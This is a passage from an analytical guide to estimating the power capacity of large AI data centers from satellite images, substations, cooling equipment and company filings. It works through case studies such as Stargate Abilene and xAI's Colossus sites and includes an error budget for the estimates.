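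Counting a spare transformer inflates the estimate more than counting a spare chiller, because a substation has only a few transformers. Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a campus that needs 150 MW and could use two 80 MVA transformers, or three for N+1 redundancy. Two supply 152 MW at a power factor of 0.95, just above what the campus needs, but only 144 MW at 0.90. An analyst who saw three and counted them all would estimate 228 MW at a power factor of 0.95, about 50% more than the campus needs.

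An image can't show which transformer is the spare. In the N+1 version, all three share the load, and each runs at about two-thirds of its rating. Running all three exposes early faults and keeps the spare from deteriorating, as an unused transformer can.

### Which visible parts show the size

The number of main transformers is the most useful clue. They are usually the largest boxes in the yard, and walls often separate them so that an oil fire in one can't spread to the next. At very high voltages, some utilities use three single-phase tanks in place of one three-phase transformer, so three identical tanks close together may be one transformer, and a fourth may be its spare.

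Analysts can also count bays. A bay is the set of breakers and switches that connects one line or one transformer, so a row of identical bays shows how many connections the yard has. As with generators, an empty pad next to a finished bay is probably for a later unit.

Tank size is a poor guide to a transformer's rating. In transformers of similar design, voltage grows with the cross-section of the core and current with the cross-section of the wire. Both areas grow with the square of the transformer's length, so the product of voltage and current, the MVA rating, grows with the fourth power. Doubling the rating therefore makes the transformer only about 19% longer. On a transformer 8 m long, a measurement error of one 50 cm pixel changes the estimated rating by about a quarter. Comparing tanks at different voltages is even less reliable, because higher voltages need more insulation and wider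 gaps.

Radiators are the banks of thin metal fins on the sides of the tank. Hot oil from the coils flows through them and cools. The temperature of the coils limits how much current the transformer can carry, so blowing air over the radiators raises its rating. Many American transformers have three ratings for this reason, such as 60/80/100 MVA. The first applies with no fans running, the second with one set of fans and the third with all of them.

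A transformer running at its 100 MVA rating carries 1.67 times as much current as at its 60 MVA rating, and its coils produce about 2.8 times as much heat. The fans that help remove this heat often hang on the sides of the radiators or underneath them, where a vertical image doesn't show them. The highest of the transformer's three ratings is the right one for peak capacity. If a document lists only "60 MVA" for each of four such transformers, an analyst would calculate 228 MW instead of 380 MW.

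The voltage of the incoming line helps narrow the rating. At a current of 1,000 amperes, a 138 kV line carries about 239 MVA and a 345 kV line about 598 MVA. Higher voltages need longer insulators and more space between conductors, so the towers and the yard are larger. A utility map is a more reliable source for the voltage than the size of the towers or the yard.

Ontiveros and colleagues put typical high-voltage transformers at 50 to 100 MVA, but the largest AI sites have used much larger ones. *Abilene Data Center Development*, a project page from Mortenson, which built the substations at Stargate Abilene, describes a 345 kV substation with five main transformers and a capacity of 1 GW. At 100 MVA each and a power factor of 0.95, five transformers would supply 475 MW, less than half the stated capacity. The table shows the ratings that these examples imply at the same power factor.

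| Example | Incoming voltage | Main transformers | Stated capacity | Rating of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus described by Ontiveros and colleagues | 230 kV | 2, or 3 with a spare | 150 MW | 80 MVA |
| Abilene, first substation as built | 138 kV | 2, if each bay had one | 200 MW | 105 MVA |
| Abilene, second substation | 345 kV | 5 | 1,000 MW | 211 MVA, or 263 MVA if one is a spare |

The last row has two values because Mortenson mentions a spare transformer that stays in service but doesn't make clear whether it is one of the five.

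### Small transformers beside the halls

The transformers next to the halls are usually rated at 2.5 or 3 MVA, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Each is a box perhaps 2 to 3 m on a side, or 7 to 10 pixels wide in a 30 cm resolution image. They tend to stand in regular groups, often next to the backup generators.

Counting them gives an estimate for each building, which the main substation can't provide. At the Microsoft site with 48 MW buildings, each of the five halls has four transformers of 3 MVA:

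1. The building has 5 × 4 = 20 transformers, or 60 MVA.
2. At a power factor of 0.95, they can supply 57 MW of facility power.
3. At a peak PUE of 1.2, this is 47.5 MW of IT power.

The result is within about 1% of the 48 MW that Ontiveros and colleagues give for the building. The same count would give 39.6 MW with a rating of 2.5 MVA, so the analyst should look for a permit or a photograph of the label to confirm the rating. The analyst should also check whether the cooling equipment has separate transformers. If it does and the count omits them, dividing by the full peak PUE underestimates the IT power.

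An estimate from these transformers isn't independent of one from generators, because where a site has generators, there is one for each transformer. Counting the transformers is most useful at sites without backup generators, such as Meta's tent-like halls, where the computers still need low-voltage electricity.

A large transformer count can be misleading if the transformers' rating is unknown. Burns & McDonnell (2023), an engineering firm, describes a data center in Temple, Texas, with a 138 kV substation, 100 transformers and a floor area of 150,000 square feet (13,900 m²). If each transformer is rated at 2.5 MVA, together they could supply about 238 MW, or 17 kW per square meter, which is more than four times the density at Microsoft's Fairwater site. The transformers may be smaller than usual, or many may be backups.

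The small transformers also show how much of a substation's capacity is left for later buildings. Suppose a campus has four of the Microsoft buildings and a substation with four 100 MVA transformers, none of them spare. The buildings can draw 4 × 57 = 228 MW of the substation's 380 MW. The remaining 152 MW is enough for two more buildings and two-thirds of another.

These cues should remain useful for a few more years. Bontigui and colleagues expect data centers to keep using small conventional transformers until solid-state transformers, which use power electronics to do the same job, arrive at scale in about 2029. The chipmaker Infineon claims that solid-state transformers can be 14 times smaller, so the current relationship between size and rating would not apply to them.

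### The third substation at Colossus 1

The Federation of American Scientists used substations to estimate the grid supply of xAI's first Colossus site. In July 2024, the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), marked an image of the site to show an 8 MW substation northeast of the building and a future 150 MW substation to the northwest. A satellite image from October 2025 showed a third substation to the southeast. Because it was roughly the same size as the northwestern one, the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

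MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) supports this. The site was receiving 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the first new one, and a second new substation was being built to supply another 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists called its own inference broadly accurate but took the difference between 142 and 150 MW as a sign that images can't give exact figures.

xAI had asked for 150 MW in total, and subtracting the old substation's 8 MW leaves 142 MW, so the difference probably doesn't reflect the equipment's capacity. The figures are the amounts of power the utility agreed to deliver, and the transformers may be able to carry more. The case is also a demonstration rather than a blind test, because the utility had published its figure before the satellite took the October image.

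A substation's supply can change greatly without an obvious change in the yard, as it did at the old substation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*, the substation had 8 MW available when the site opened in July 2024, and MLGW upgraded it to 50 MW that summer. By the 2025 update it was supplying 8 MW again, presumably because the new substation had taken over most of the load.

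A finished substation may also need approval before it can supply power. MLGW's update said the second 150 MW still needed approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis. WKMS's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning* (2026) reports that the TVA board voted on February 11, 2026 to sell xAI power in Memphis, starting at 150 MW, but doesn't name the substation. If this was the approval MLGW was waiting for, then even though the third substation looked complete, it could not have supplied its 150 MW in November 2025, when Epoch AI assumed it was powering the building.

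Even the full 300 MW isn't always available, since xAI has agreed to cut its use of grid power when demand is high.

### Why substations usually give an upper bound

Large transformers are custom-made and usually take more than a year to arrive, so owners order them early for the whole campus. At Abilene, Mortenson had fully energized the 1 GW substation by March 10, 2026. This and the older 200 MW substation gave the site at least 1,200 MW of grid capacity. Only two buildings were running then, with a facility power of about 288 MW, so an estimate based on the substations would have been about four times the actual figure. By November, all eight buildings were estimated to be running at about 1,150 MW, and the same estimate would have been only 4% too high.

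It was also hard to tell from satellite images when the Abilene substation began operating. Epoch AI judged that it looked close to completion on January 15, 2026, but Mortenson had already energized the first transformer on December 19, 2025. Three of the five transformers were temporary, and Mortenson was due to replace them by October 2026. Images taken during the replacement could show more or fewer than five transformers without any lasting change in capacity.

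A second reason for caution is that a nearby substation may serve other customers. Colossus 1 shares its industrial park with a steel mill, a gas power plant and a wastewater plant, and a substation there could serve any of them. Near Colossus 2, MLGW's update describes a "very large" substation just west of the building, but MLGW (2025) stated in July 2025 that it was supplying the site with only about 0.5 MW and was not powering the supercomputer. An analyst who assigned that substation to the data center would have counted power the data center wasn't receiving. Lines or cables running from a substation to the data halls are better evidence that it supplies them than proximity is.

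### When substations understate the capacity

At Colossus 1, 300 MW from the grid would support 214 to 250 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4 to 1.2. The site's gas turbines and batteries can account for the rest of its estimated 340 MW.

The first Abilene substation also looks too small for the buildings it was meant to serve. Epoch AI judged it sufficient for the first two buildings, but its 200 MW capacity is less than their 288 MW of facility power. Mortenson added a third bay in 2024, using a transformer from a nearby substation. If that transformer matched the other two, it raised the capacity to about 300 MW, which could explain the difference. On-site generation may also have filled the gap. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reports that the project added a 340 MW gas plant because the 200 MW substation would not be enough.

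SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* found no substation at Colossus 2 in August 2025, although 119 chillers were already on the site. According to Cleanview, turbines across the state line in Mississippi supply the buildings through medium-voltage lines. Power at that voltage can go straight to the small transformers beside the halls, so the site didn't need a high-voltage substation.

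Colossus 2 had an estimated 946 MW of IT power by August 2026, but TVA did not connect it to the grid until around the start of December. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, quotes Elon Musk saying the connection will provide "almost a gigawatt" of additional power, which TVA did not confirm. Even a full gigawatt would be less than the 1,135 to 1,324 MW that the facility needs at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

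When a substation is inside a building, its transformers can't be counted in satellite images. The incoming lines can still indicate the voltage, and the small transformers beside the halls may be outdoors. If neither is visible, the analyst should record the grid supply as unknown, because the lack of a visible substation isn't evidence of a small site.

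## Checking the estimates against each other and against signs of operation

For one building at Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. It settled on 147 MW, which is below the range's midpoint of about 165 MW. To choose well, an analyst has to work out which estimates repeat the same information and which are only upper bounds. Determining whether the building is running yet requires different evidence.

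### Comparing estimates at Stargate Abilene

Epoch AI took some of the six estimates from direct reports of power capacity and others from its cooling and chip models. It calls 147 MW the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

The rows below make a similar comparison using public figures, although they may differ from Epoch AI's six. Crusoe, which is developing the campus, reported 103 MW of IT power per building, according to Epoch AI. Crusoe also disclosed that each building has 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* gives 1.2 GW for the finished eight-building campus. Two rows use statements by Oracle, which owns the chips.

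| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle: 200 MW operational in two buildings | 200 / 2 × 1.4 | 140 MW |
| Crusoe: 103 MW of IT power per building | 103 × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Oracle: 618 MW in six buildings | 618 / 6 × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Crusoe: 50,000 chips per building | 50,000 × 1.2 kW × 1.74 × 1.4 | 146 MW |
| Plan for the whole campus | 1,200 / 8 | 150 MW |
| Two substations with 1,200 MW together | 1,200 / 8 | 150 MW |
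| On-site gas plant of 360 MW, if meant for two buildings | 360 / 2 | 180 MW |

In the chip calculation, 1.2 kW is Nvidia's maximum rating for each chip in a GB200 rack, and 1.74 is Epoch AI's ratio of IT power to chip power for that rack.

The first four rows assume a peak PUE of 1.4. If the true value were 1.3, their estimates would fall to between 130 and 136 MW, while the other three would stay the same. As a check on this ratio, the campus plan's 1,200 MW divided by eight buildings' total IT power of 824 MW is 1.46, which is slightly above 1.4, as expected if the plan includes some margin.

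Several rows also repeat one another. Oracle's 618 MW is exactly six times Crusoe's 103 MW, so the two companies are probably quoting the same design figure, and the 200 MW looks like the same figure rounded. The substations match the campus plan because they were sized for it. The seven rows therefore contain about four separate pieces of information: the design figure, the chip count, the plan and the gas plant.

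This matters because agreement between estimates reduces the error only as far as the estimates are independent. If each of n estimates has a typical error of σ, and a share ρ of the error variance is common to all of them, the error of their average is:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

The average of six independent estimates has 41% of the error of a single estimate. If half of the error variance is shared, for example because most of the estimates use the same PUE, the average still has 76% of a single estimate's error.

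The high end of the range is also the least plausible. At 190 MW each, the eight buildings would need 1,520 MW. The substations provide 1,200 MW, so the gas plant would have to run at almost 90% of its capacity whenever the site was at full load. At 147 MW each, the buildings would need 1,176 MW, which the grid connection can supply alone. The capacities of the substations and the gas plant give upper bounds, so an analyst shouldn't average them with the other estimates.

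The 147 MW probably comes from a slightly different IT figure. Epoch AI's satellite viewer for the site listed 421 MW of IT power when four buildings were running. That is about 105 MW per building, or 147 MW after multiplying by the peak PUE of 1.4. The site's main page now uses Crusoe's figure of 103 MW, which gives 144 MW. The 2% difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the peak PUE.

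Counting the chillers is another way to test the estimate. At a cooling overhead of 1.1, 103 MW of IT power needs 113 MW of cooling capacity, or 42 of the site's 24-fan chillers at 2.7 MW each. If there are 50 beside the building, the extra eight could be spares. A count of 30 would be harder to explain, and would suggest either much larger chillers or equipment that hasn't arrived.

Comparing estimates also resolves an ambiguity in the chip count. Nvidia uses "GB200" for a module with two AI chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean single chips. The power figures at Abilene confirm this, because 100,000 chips would need about 292 MW of facility power per building, far more than the figure in any other row.

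### Colossus 2 from 200 MW to more than 1 GW

xAI's second Memphis site grew about fourfold between October 2025 and June 2026, so estimates of its capacity had to change as it expanded. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reported 119 chillers in August 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 in September. Both initially estimated 200 MW of cooling. Their agreement is good evidence for the number of chillers but weaker evidence for the cooling capacity, since both may have relied on similar catalogue ratings.

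They differed on whether the power supply was ready. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described seven 35 MW gas turbines operating across the state line in Mississippi, while Epoch AI thought the turbines there weren't yet fully connected. Seven such turbines supply 245 MW, enough for 175 to 204 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

| Date | Main evidence | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
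|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 chillers, turbines not fully connected | – |
| October 19, 2025 | Turbines and batteries look connected | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | First array of dry coolers almost complete, two more under construction | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | First array in operation, second about half complete, more chillers | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, generation for about 900 MW | 946 MW |
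| Early November 2026 | – | 946 MW |
| Late November 2026 | – | 1,246 MW |

#### The 1 GW claim

In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, reports that Epoch AI's researchers disputed this with a satellite image and put the site's cooling capacity at only about 350 MW.

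At an overhead of 1.1, that much cooling supports 318 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's timeline still gives 239 MW for mid-January, probably because the new dry coolers weren't finished and there was no sign that more chips were running. xAI advertised the site as having 550,000 Blackwell chips. At Abilene's 2.06 kW of IT power per chip, these would need about 1,130 MW, about three and a half times what the visible cooling could support.

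Cold weather is the best argument for Musk's figure. Cooling capacities are normally given for a hot day, and dry coolers can remove much more heat in winter. If liquid reaches them at 53 °C, it is 18 °C hotter than the air on a 35 °C day but 48 °C hotter on a 5 °C day, so they can remove about 2.7 times as much heat on the colder day. If chillers provided 200 of the 350 MW and dry coolers the other 150 MW, the dry coolers could have removed 400 MW in January. The total would then have been about 600 MW, or somewhat more if the chillers' capacity also rose.

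Even if 1 GW meant facility power, this cooling capacity would not have been enough. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the computers would draw 714 MW and produce a cooling load of 786 MW. In cold weather, cooling uses less electricity, so the computers could draw more at the same facility power and would need more heat removed. The claim could still have been true of the chips the company had bought or the power it had arranged, since neither requires cooling on the site.

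Epoch AI was also too optimistic. In November 2025, it expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, but it later estimated IT power in April at 490 MW, which corresponds to 588 to 686 MW of facility power. Only its June estimate is above 1 GW.

SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, repeated the claim when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 1, describes the company as the first to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". An image taken before that date implies well under 1 GW, and one taken after it implies 1,135 to 1,324 MW, so the images neither confirm nor refute the claim for that date. They also can't show whether the cluster is "coherent", meaning that its chips can all work on one training run.

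#### What the filing's megawatts measure

The same registration statement gives more useful numbers, which Epoch AI quotes:

| Group of chips | Number | "Compute power" | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster, GB200 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 1.91 kW |
| Second cluster, GB300 | 110,000 | 220 MW | 2.00 kW |
| Next phase, GB300 | At least 220,000 | Over 400 MW | 1.82 kW |
| Total | At least 440,000 | Over 830 MW | 1.89 kW |

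Epoch AI reads "compute power" as server power and multiplies it by 1.14 to get IT power:

- For October 2025, 210 × 1.14 = 239 MW.
- For April 2026, 430 × 1.14 = 490 MW.
- For June 2026, 830 × 1.14 = 946 MW.

If "compute power" already includes switches and other shared equipment, the June figure should be 830 MW. This reading can be checked against Abilene, which also began with GB200 chips and where Crusoe's figure of 103 MW for all the IT equipment works out to 2.06 kW per chip. For the first cluster at Colossus 2, Epoch AI's reading gives 2.18 kW per chip, 6% higher than at Abilene, and treating shared equipment as already included gives 1.91 kW, 7% lower. These differences are too similar in size to favor either reading.

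The equipment fits the lower figure slightly better. Cooling for 850 MW and generation for 900 MW are each enough for 830 MW of IT power, but not for 946 MW. However, the shortfalls are only 10% and 5%, and estimates from equipment can easily be off by that much. The filing's numbers are also minimums. If the last group used 2 kW per chip, like the second cluster, the total would be 870 MW, or 992 MW after multiplying by 1.14.

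SpaceX described the last 400 MW in its filing as its next phase of expansion, so the filing alone doesn't establish that the chips were running by June 15. Epoch AI used the cooling and turbines in the images to judge that the expansion had happened on time, and took the number of megawatts from the filing. For June, a range of 830 to 946 MW is fairer than 946 MW alone.

Epoch AI has since raised the figure again, from 946 MW in early November to 1,246 MW by the end of the month, when it ranked Colossus 2 first. The extra 300 MW is about half of what Epoch AI had expected the site to add by early 2027.

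The late-November page describes the site as "drawing" 1,246 MW, but that number is a capacity. The same page says data centers of this kind consume 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, which would be about 750 to 1,000 MW for Colossus 2.

### When a finished building starts to operate

A building can look complete for months before its computers run. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to finish the interior and install the racks. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI doesn't count the building as operating until there is evidence of both.

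Abilene's fourth building took longer than the 150 days to start operating. Its roof was complete by September 26, 2025, so that period ended no later than February 23, 2026. Some chillers were missing in January. The building looked finished by March 24, but Epoch AI dates the start of its operation to May 23, at least 239 days after the roof was complete.

Parked cars were part of the evidence for whether each building was operating. In September 2025, many cars stood in neat rows beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment surrounded Building 2. In March 2026, fewer cars stood beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the first two, which suggested that the newer pair was still starting up. Parked cars are weak evidence by themselves, since they may belong to construction workers or visitors, and a data center needs few staff once it is running.

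A statement from Oracle then confirmed the delay. On April 22, the company said 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which matches two buildings. An analyst who counted every building with complete cooling equipment would have reported 412 MW of IT power at that time, twice the correct figure. Epoch AI allowed another month after the statement for Buildings 3 and 4 to start.

Official documents can also help establish dates. A filing with the Texas licensing department gave December 24, 2025, as the expected completion date for four data halls in Building 2. Epoch AI used that date because Building 2 looked as complete as Building 1 in an image from January 15. The expected date alone would have been weaker evidence because builders often miss such dates.

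Oracle said on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimated that Building 8 would start operating in early November. It reasoned that the building looked in March roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 had started about seven months later. But Epoch AI's own timeline has Building 3 starting on May 23, nearly eight months after the September image. The same interval would put Building 8's start in late November. About 206 of the site's 824 MW therefore depend on a date that could easily be wrong by several weeks.

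Company statements need careful reading because companies use "operational" in different ways. Some mean that a building has begun to draw power, and others mean that its computers are online. In September, Oracle used the word "delivered", which Epoch AI takes to mean that the chips are installed and ready to use.

### Moving fans and water vapor

Moving fans are more direct evidence than cars that a data center is operating. Many satellites record the different colors of an image a fraction of a second apart. A moving fan blade appears in a different place in each color, which creates colored fringes that a stationary fan doesn't have. At 150 turns a minute, a fan makes a quarter turn in a tenth of a second.

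In August 2026, Epoch AI judged that Building 5 at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia was operating, partly because some of the cooling tower fans had colored fringes in satellite images. It lists the site's IT power at that time as 170 MW.

The fringes don't show how much of its capacity the building was using. Only some of the fans had them, and the others could have been spares, or switched off because the load was low or the air was cool. Fan speed is also hard to read from an image, and a fan at half speed moves half the air. A lack of fringes is also only weak evidence that fans were off, because small chiller fans are only a few pixels wide and their fringes may not be visible.

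A white plume can also reveal a cooling tower. It forms when the tower's warm, damp air mixes with cold outside air. Suppose the air leaves the tower saturated at 20 °C, with about 14.7 grams of water vapor per kilogram of dry air, and the outside air is at 0 °C with 3 grams. An equal mixture is at about 10 °C and contains 8.9 grams, but air at that temperature can hold only 7.6 grams, so the excess condenses into visible droplets.

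On a hot, dry day, the mixture of tower exhaust and outside air stays well below saturation, so no plume forms even at full load. A plume is therefore good evidence that a tower is operating, but the absence of one is informative only in cold weather. Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers without wet pads add no water to the air, so they don't produce this kind of plume.

Drone video avoids some of these problems because several seconds of footage can show whether the fans are turning. Epoch AI uses video and thermal images from drones to help determine when data centers are operating. However, each flight shows the site at only one time, and someone has to be nearby to fly the drone.

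### Thermal images from space

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which increases with the temperature of a surface. SatVu (2025), a British company that takes thermal images from space, published a 3.5 m resolution image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to the company, distinct heat patterns in the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards show which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

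At this resolution, one pixel covers about 12 m² of ground. A chiller with 24 small fans takes up about 35 m², or less than three pixels, so the image can show whether a row of chillers is warm but not how many units in it are running. A 5.5 m cooling tower fan is less than two pixels wide.

The bitcoin mine in SatVu's image is an easy case, although SatVu presents the image as a demonstration for data centers in general. Miners can switch off whole sections when electricity is expensive, which produces a strong contrast between hot and cold areas. An AI site that runs all its buildings at 60% of capacity might look much more uniform.

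Neither SatVu nor Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, converts the mapped heat into megawatts. SynMax's thermal drone images of Microsoft's Fairwater site don't give megawatts either. They showed only a weak signal from one hall that was reportedly running, so a lack of visible heat may not mean that a hall is idle.

#### Why roof heat is a poor measure of load

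Very little of a data center's heat leaves as radiation. For example, a chiller with 24 fans might release 3.3 MW on a 35 °C day. If its top is 20 °C hotter than its surroundings, it radiates roughly 130 W more per square meter than they do, or about 4.6 kW over 35 m², which is 0.14% of the heat the chiller releases. The air that the fans blow upward carries away almost all the rest, and a thermal camera barely detects that air.

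The surface temperature depends on the air leaving the chiller, which in turn depends on the fan speed as well as the load. The following example uses the earlier 0.9 m chiller fan, first at full speed and then at half load:

| Heat released per fan | Air moved per second | Temperature of the air leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 139 kW | 7 kg | 55 °C |
| 70 kW | 7 kg | 45 °C |
| 70 kW | 3.5 kg | 55 °C |

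A chiller at half load can look as hot as one at full load if the operator slows the fans when the load falls, but it looks cooler if the fans stay at full speed. An analyst can't tell which case applies without knowing the airflow.

Cooling towers are even harder to assess from thermal images, because evaporation carries away most of their heat and the air barely warms. A tower cell that removes 7.6 MW may look cooler than a chiller that removes less than half as much, so ranking equipment by thermal brightness could put the two in the wrong order.

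Sunlight adds another error. At midday it can deliver about 1 kW per square meter, or 35 kW over the top of the same chiller, which is several times the extra radiation caused by the chiller's own heat. The sun can also make a dark roof very hot even when the hall below is empty. Night images avoid most of the error from sunlight, and SatVu's camera can take them. Bare metal, by contrast, looks colder than it is because it emits little infrared radiation.

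A transformer's heat depends more closely on load, since its coils produce a quarter as much heat at half load as at full load. But its steel core produces heat whenever the transformer is connected to power, even if it supplies none, so slight warmth is evidence only that the transformer is connected, and the computers may not be running.

Comparing identical buildings in one thermal image is more promising than estimating an absolute figure. The weather is the same for both buildings, and so is the fan control if the operator runs them alike. If the chillers at one Abilene building were warm and those at the building next to it were at air temperature, the second building would very probably be idle.

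Converting such images to megawatts would require measurements of a site's electrical load when the satellite passed, ideally at many loads and in different weather. Even without that conversion, more frequent images could show when each row of chillers starts up and whether the warm area keeps growing. Lagonsin reports that SatVu expects a future group of satellites to provide up to 20 passes a day.

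## How large the error is and where it comes from

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value, so if a site is estimated at 100 MW, the true value is probably between about 71 and 140 MW. Most of the uncertainty comes from the capacity of each cooling unit. Mistaking one type of equipment for another is rarer but can make an estimate several times too high.

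### Epoch AI's accuracy figures

Epoch AI gives four figures, and each measures something different:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Cooling model against manufacturers' specifications | Actual capacity can be up to twice as high or half as high |
| Cooling model against a known cooling capacity (two cases) | "Near-perfect" |
| Cooling model against other reference values, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips | Predictions were 77% to 118% of the reference value |
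| Any IT power estimate against the actual value | Within a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time |

Based on the catalogues, the error could be as large as a factor of two, but Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. At its reference sites, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. If the model predicts 100 MW, that range puts the reference value between 85 MW (100 / 1.18) and 130 MW (100 / 0.77).

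Epoch AI expects four in five estimates, for any site, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity, but it doesn't say how far off the rest are. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, half of the estimates are within a factor of 1.19, 95% are within 1.67, and fewer than 1% are off by more than a factor of two.

### How strong the evidence is

Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data it used to measure the errors, and the largest error was bigger before the tuning. A model usually fits the sites it was tuned on better than new ones, so the range of 77% to 118% is probably too favorable for a site Epoch AI hasn't studied.

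Some of the reference values are themselves estimates from chip counts. If their errors are unrelated to the cooling model, they make the model look less accurate than it is. But tuning the model to a reference value that is too high makes the model's estimates too high as well, and comparing the two then shows no error.

Epoch AI's description of its method doesn't give the number of reference sites, but the results suggest there were few. If errors have the spread that a factor of 1.4 implies, three sites would typically produce a range about as wide as 77% to 118%, and ten sites one almost twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. Alternatively, tuning may have narrowed the range, or 1.4 may be a cautious figure.

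A proper test would need many new sites. If eight out of ten new estimates were within a factor of 1.4, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would still run from about 49% to 94%.

The two near-perfect matches are also somewhat doubtful. Epoch AI's published example of such a match is Google Omaha, where the permit's water flow covers two buildings but the model's estimate covers only one. If Omaha is one of the two matches, the estimate there was actually off by a factor of two, the largest error that the catalogues allow.

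Colossus 2 is a fairer check because the cooling estimates were made before the company filing. The estimates were 84% and 90% of the IT power that Epoch AI later derived from the filing. Both are within the reported range, but they come from a single site, and the filing's definition of power is uncertain.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the first Colossus site gave roughly 200 to 500 MW, "in line with" a published capacity of 300 MW. This is a weak test because any published figure in that range would have agreed. The 300 MW figure is also the site's grid supply, not counting its gas turbines.

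### An error budget

An error budget lists each source of error with its size, so that an analyst can see which one to work on. Adding a term for spares to the earlier formula for IT power gives:

IT power = number of units × capacity per unit × share of units that aren't spares / cooling overhead

The ranges below are illustrative judgments, not measurements. A factor of 1.3 means the true value has an 80% chance of being between the estimate divided by 1.3 and the estimate multiplied by 1.3.

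| Source of error | 80% range | What the range corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | 1.05 | Two units too many or too few out of 40 |
| Capacity per unit | 1.3 | About the largest gap between Epoch AI's model and a reference value |
| Redundancy | 1.15 | Zero to six spares among 24 units, with a best guess of three |
| Cooling overhead | 1.1 | An overhead of 1.0 to 1.21, with a best guess of 1.1 |
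| Wrong type of equipment | – | A separate possibility, not a range |

Miscounting includes mistakes about which units are in service. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* notes colored fringes, a sign of motion, on only a few of Building 1's fans. Counting only those fans would give a much lower figure than counting all the installed ones. A range of 1.05 therefore suits a finished building with a clear image, but the range should be wider for a building that is still starting up.

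The four factors multiply each other, so their logarithms add. If the errors are independent, an analyst can combine them by adding the squares of the logarithms and taking the square root:

1. The natural logarithms of 1.05, 1.3, 1.15 and 1.1 are 0.049, 0.262, 0.140 and 0.095.
2. Their squares are 0.0024, 0.0688, 0.0195 and 0.0091, which add up to 0.0998.
3. The square root of 0.0998 is 0.316.
4. The combined factor is e^0.316 = 1.37.

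An estimate of 100 MW then has an 80% range of 73 to 137 MW, a factor of 1.37 in either direction. Multiplying the four factors directly would give 1.73, but that assumes every error is large and in the same direction. The factor of 1.37 is close to Epoch AI's 1.4, which is reassuring but doesn't confirm the estimate, because slightly different judgments would have given a different factor.

Capacity per unit accounts for 69% of the sum in the second step, redundancy for 20%, overhead for 9% and miscounting for 2%. Better information about the units is therefore worth much more than a better count:

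| What the analyst learns | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.37 |
| The exact number of units | 1.37 |
| The exact cooling overhead | 1.35 |
| The exact number of spares | 1.33 |
| The model of the units, which narrows their capacity to a factor of 1.1 | 1.22 |

An analyst who knows only the range of capacities in the catalogues might use a factor of two for the error in the units' capacity. The combined factor would then be 2.04, so the other three sources of error would add little.

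The errors in capacity and redundancy may not be independent. A cautious owner might run the chillers below their full rating and also buy more spares than usual, and both choices would make the power estimate too high. If the two errors always went in the same direction and grew together, the combined error factor would be 1.52.

Converting to facility power adds the uncertainty in peak PUE. If peak PUE is uncertain by a factor of 1.1, the combined uncertainty rises only from a factor of 1.37 to 1.39. The increase is probably smaller still, because errors in the overhead and in peak PUE partly cancel.

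### Mistakes that the range doesn't cover

Mistaking dry coolers for another type of equipment causes a different kind of error from the usual small ones, because the analyst applies the wrong formula. The result is off by the ratio between the two formulas. At Fairwater, Epoch AI's cooling tower model gave about four times the current estimate. If errors followed the bell curve behind the factor of 1.37, one that large would occur less than once in ten million estimates.

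When the equipment type is uncertain, it is better to calculate each alternative separately than to widen the range for every site, which would make it useless for the many sites where the type is clear. Suppose the analyst thinks a building's units are chillers, which gives 100 MW of IT power, but sees a 10% chance that they are dry coolers. If they are dry coolers with liquid 10 °C hotter than the air, the same fans would support about 41 MW. The analyst can then report 73 to 137 MW, with a 10% chance that the true figure is near 41 MW. Reporting only the weighted average of 94 MW would hide how different the two possibilities are.

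Several other mistakes change an estimate by a fixed factor, often about two. Examples are counting each fan of a two-fan cooling tower as a whole tower, applying a permit for two buildings to one, and treating all four finished buildings at a site as operating when only two are. More careful measurement doesn't help with these mistakes, but a second method can if it doesn't rely on the same assumption.

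### Why errors can remain in a total

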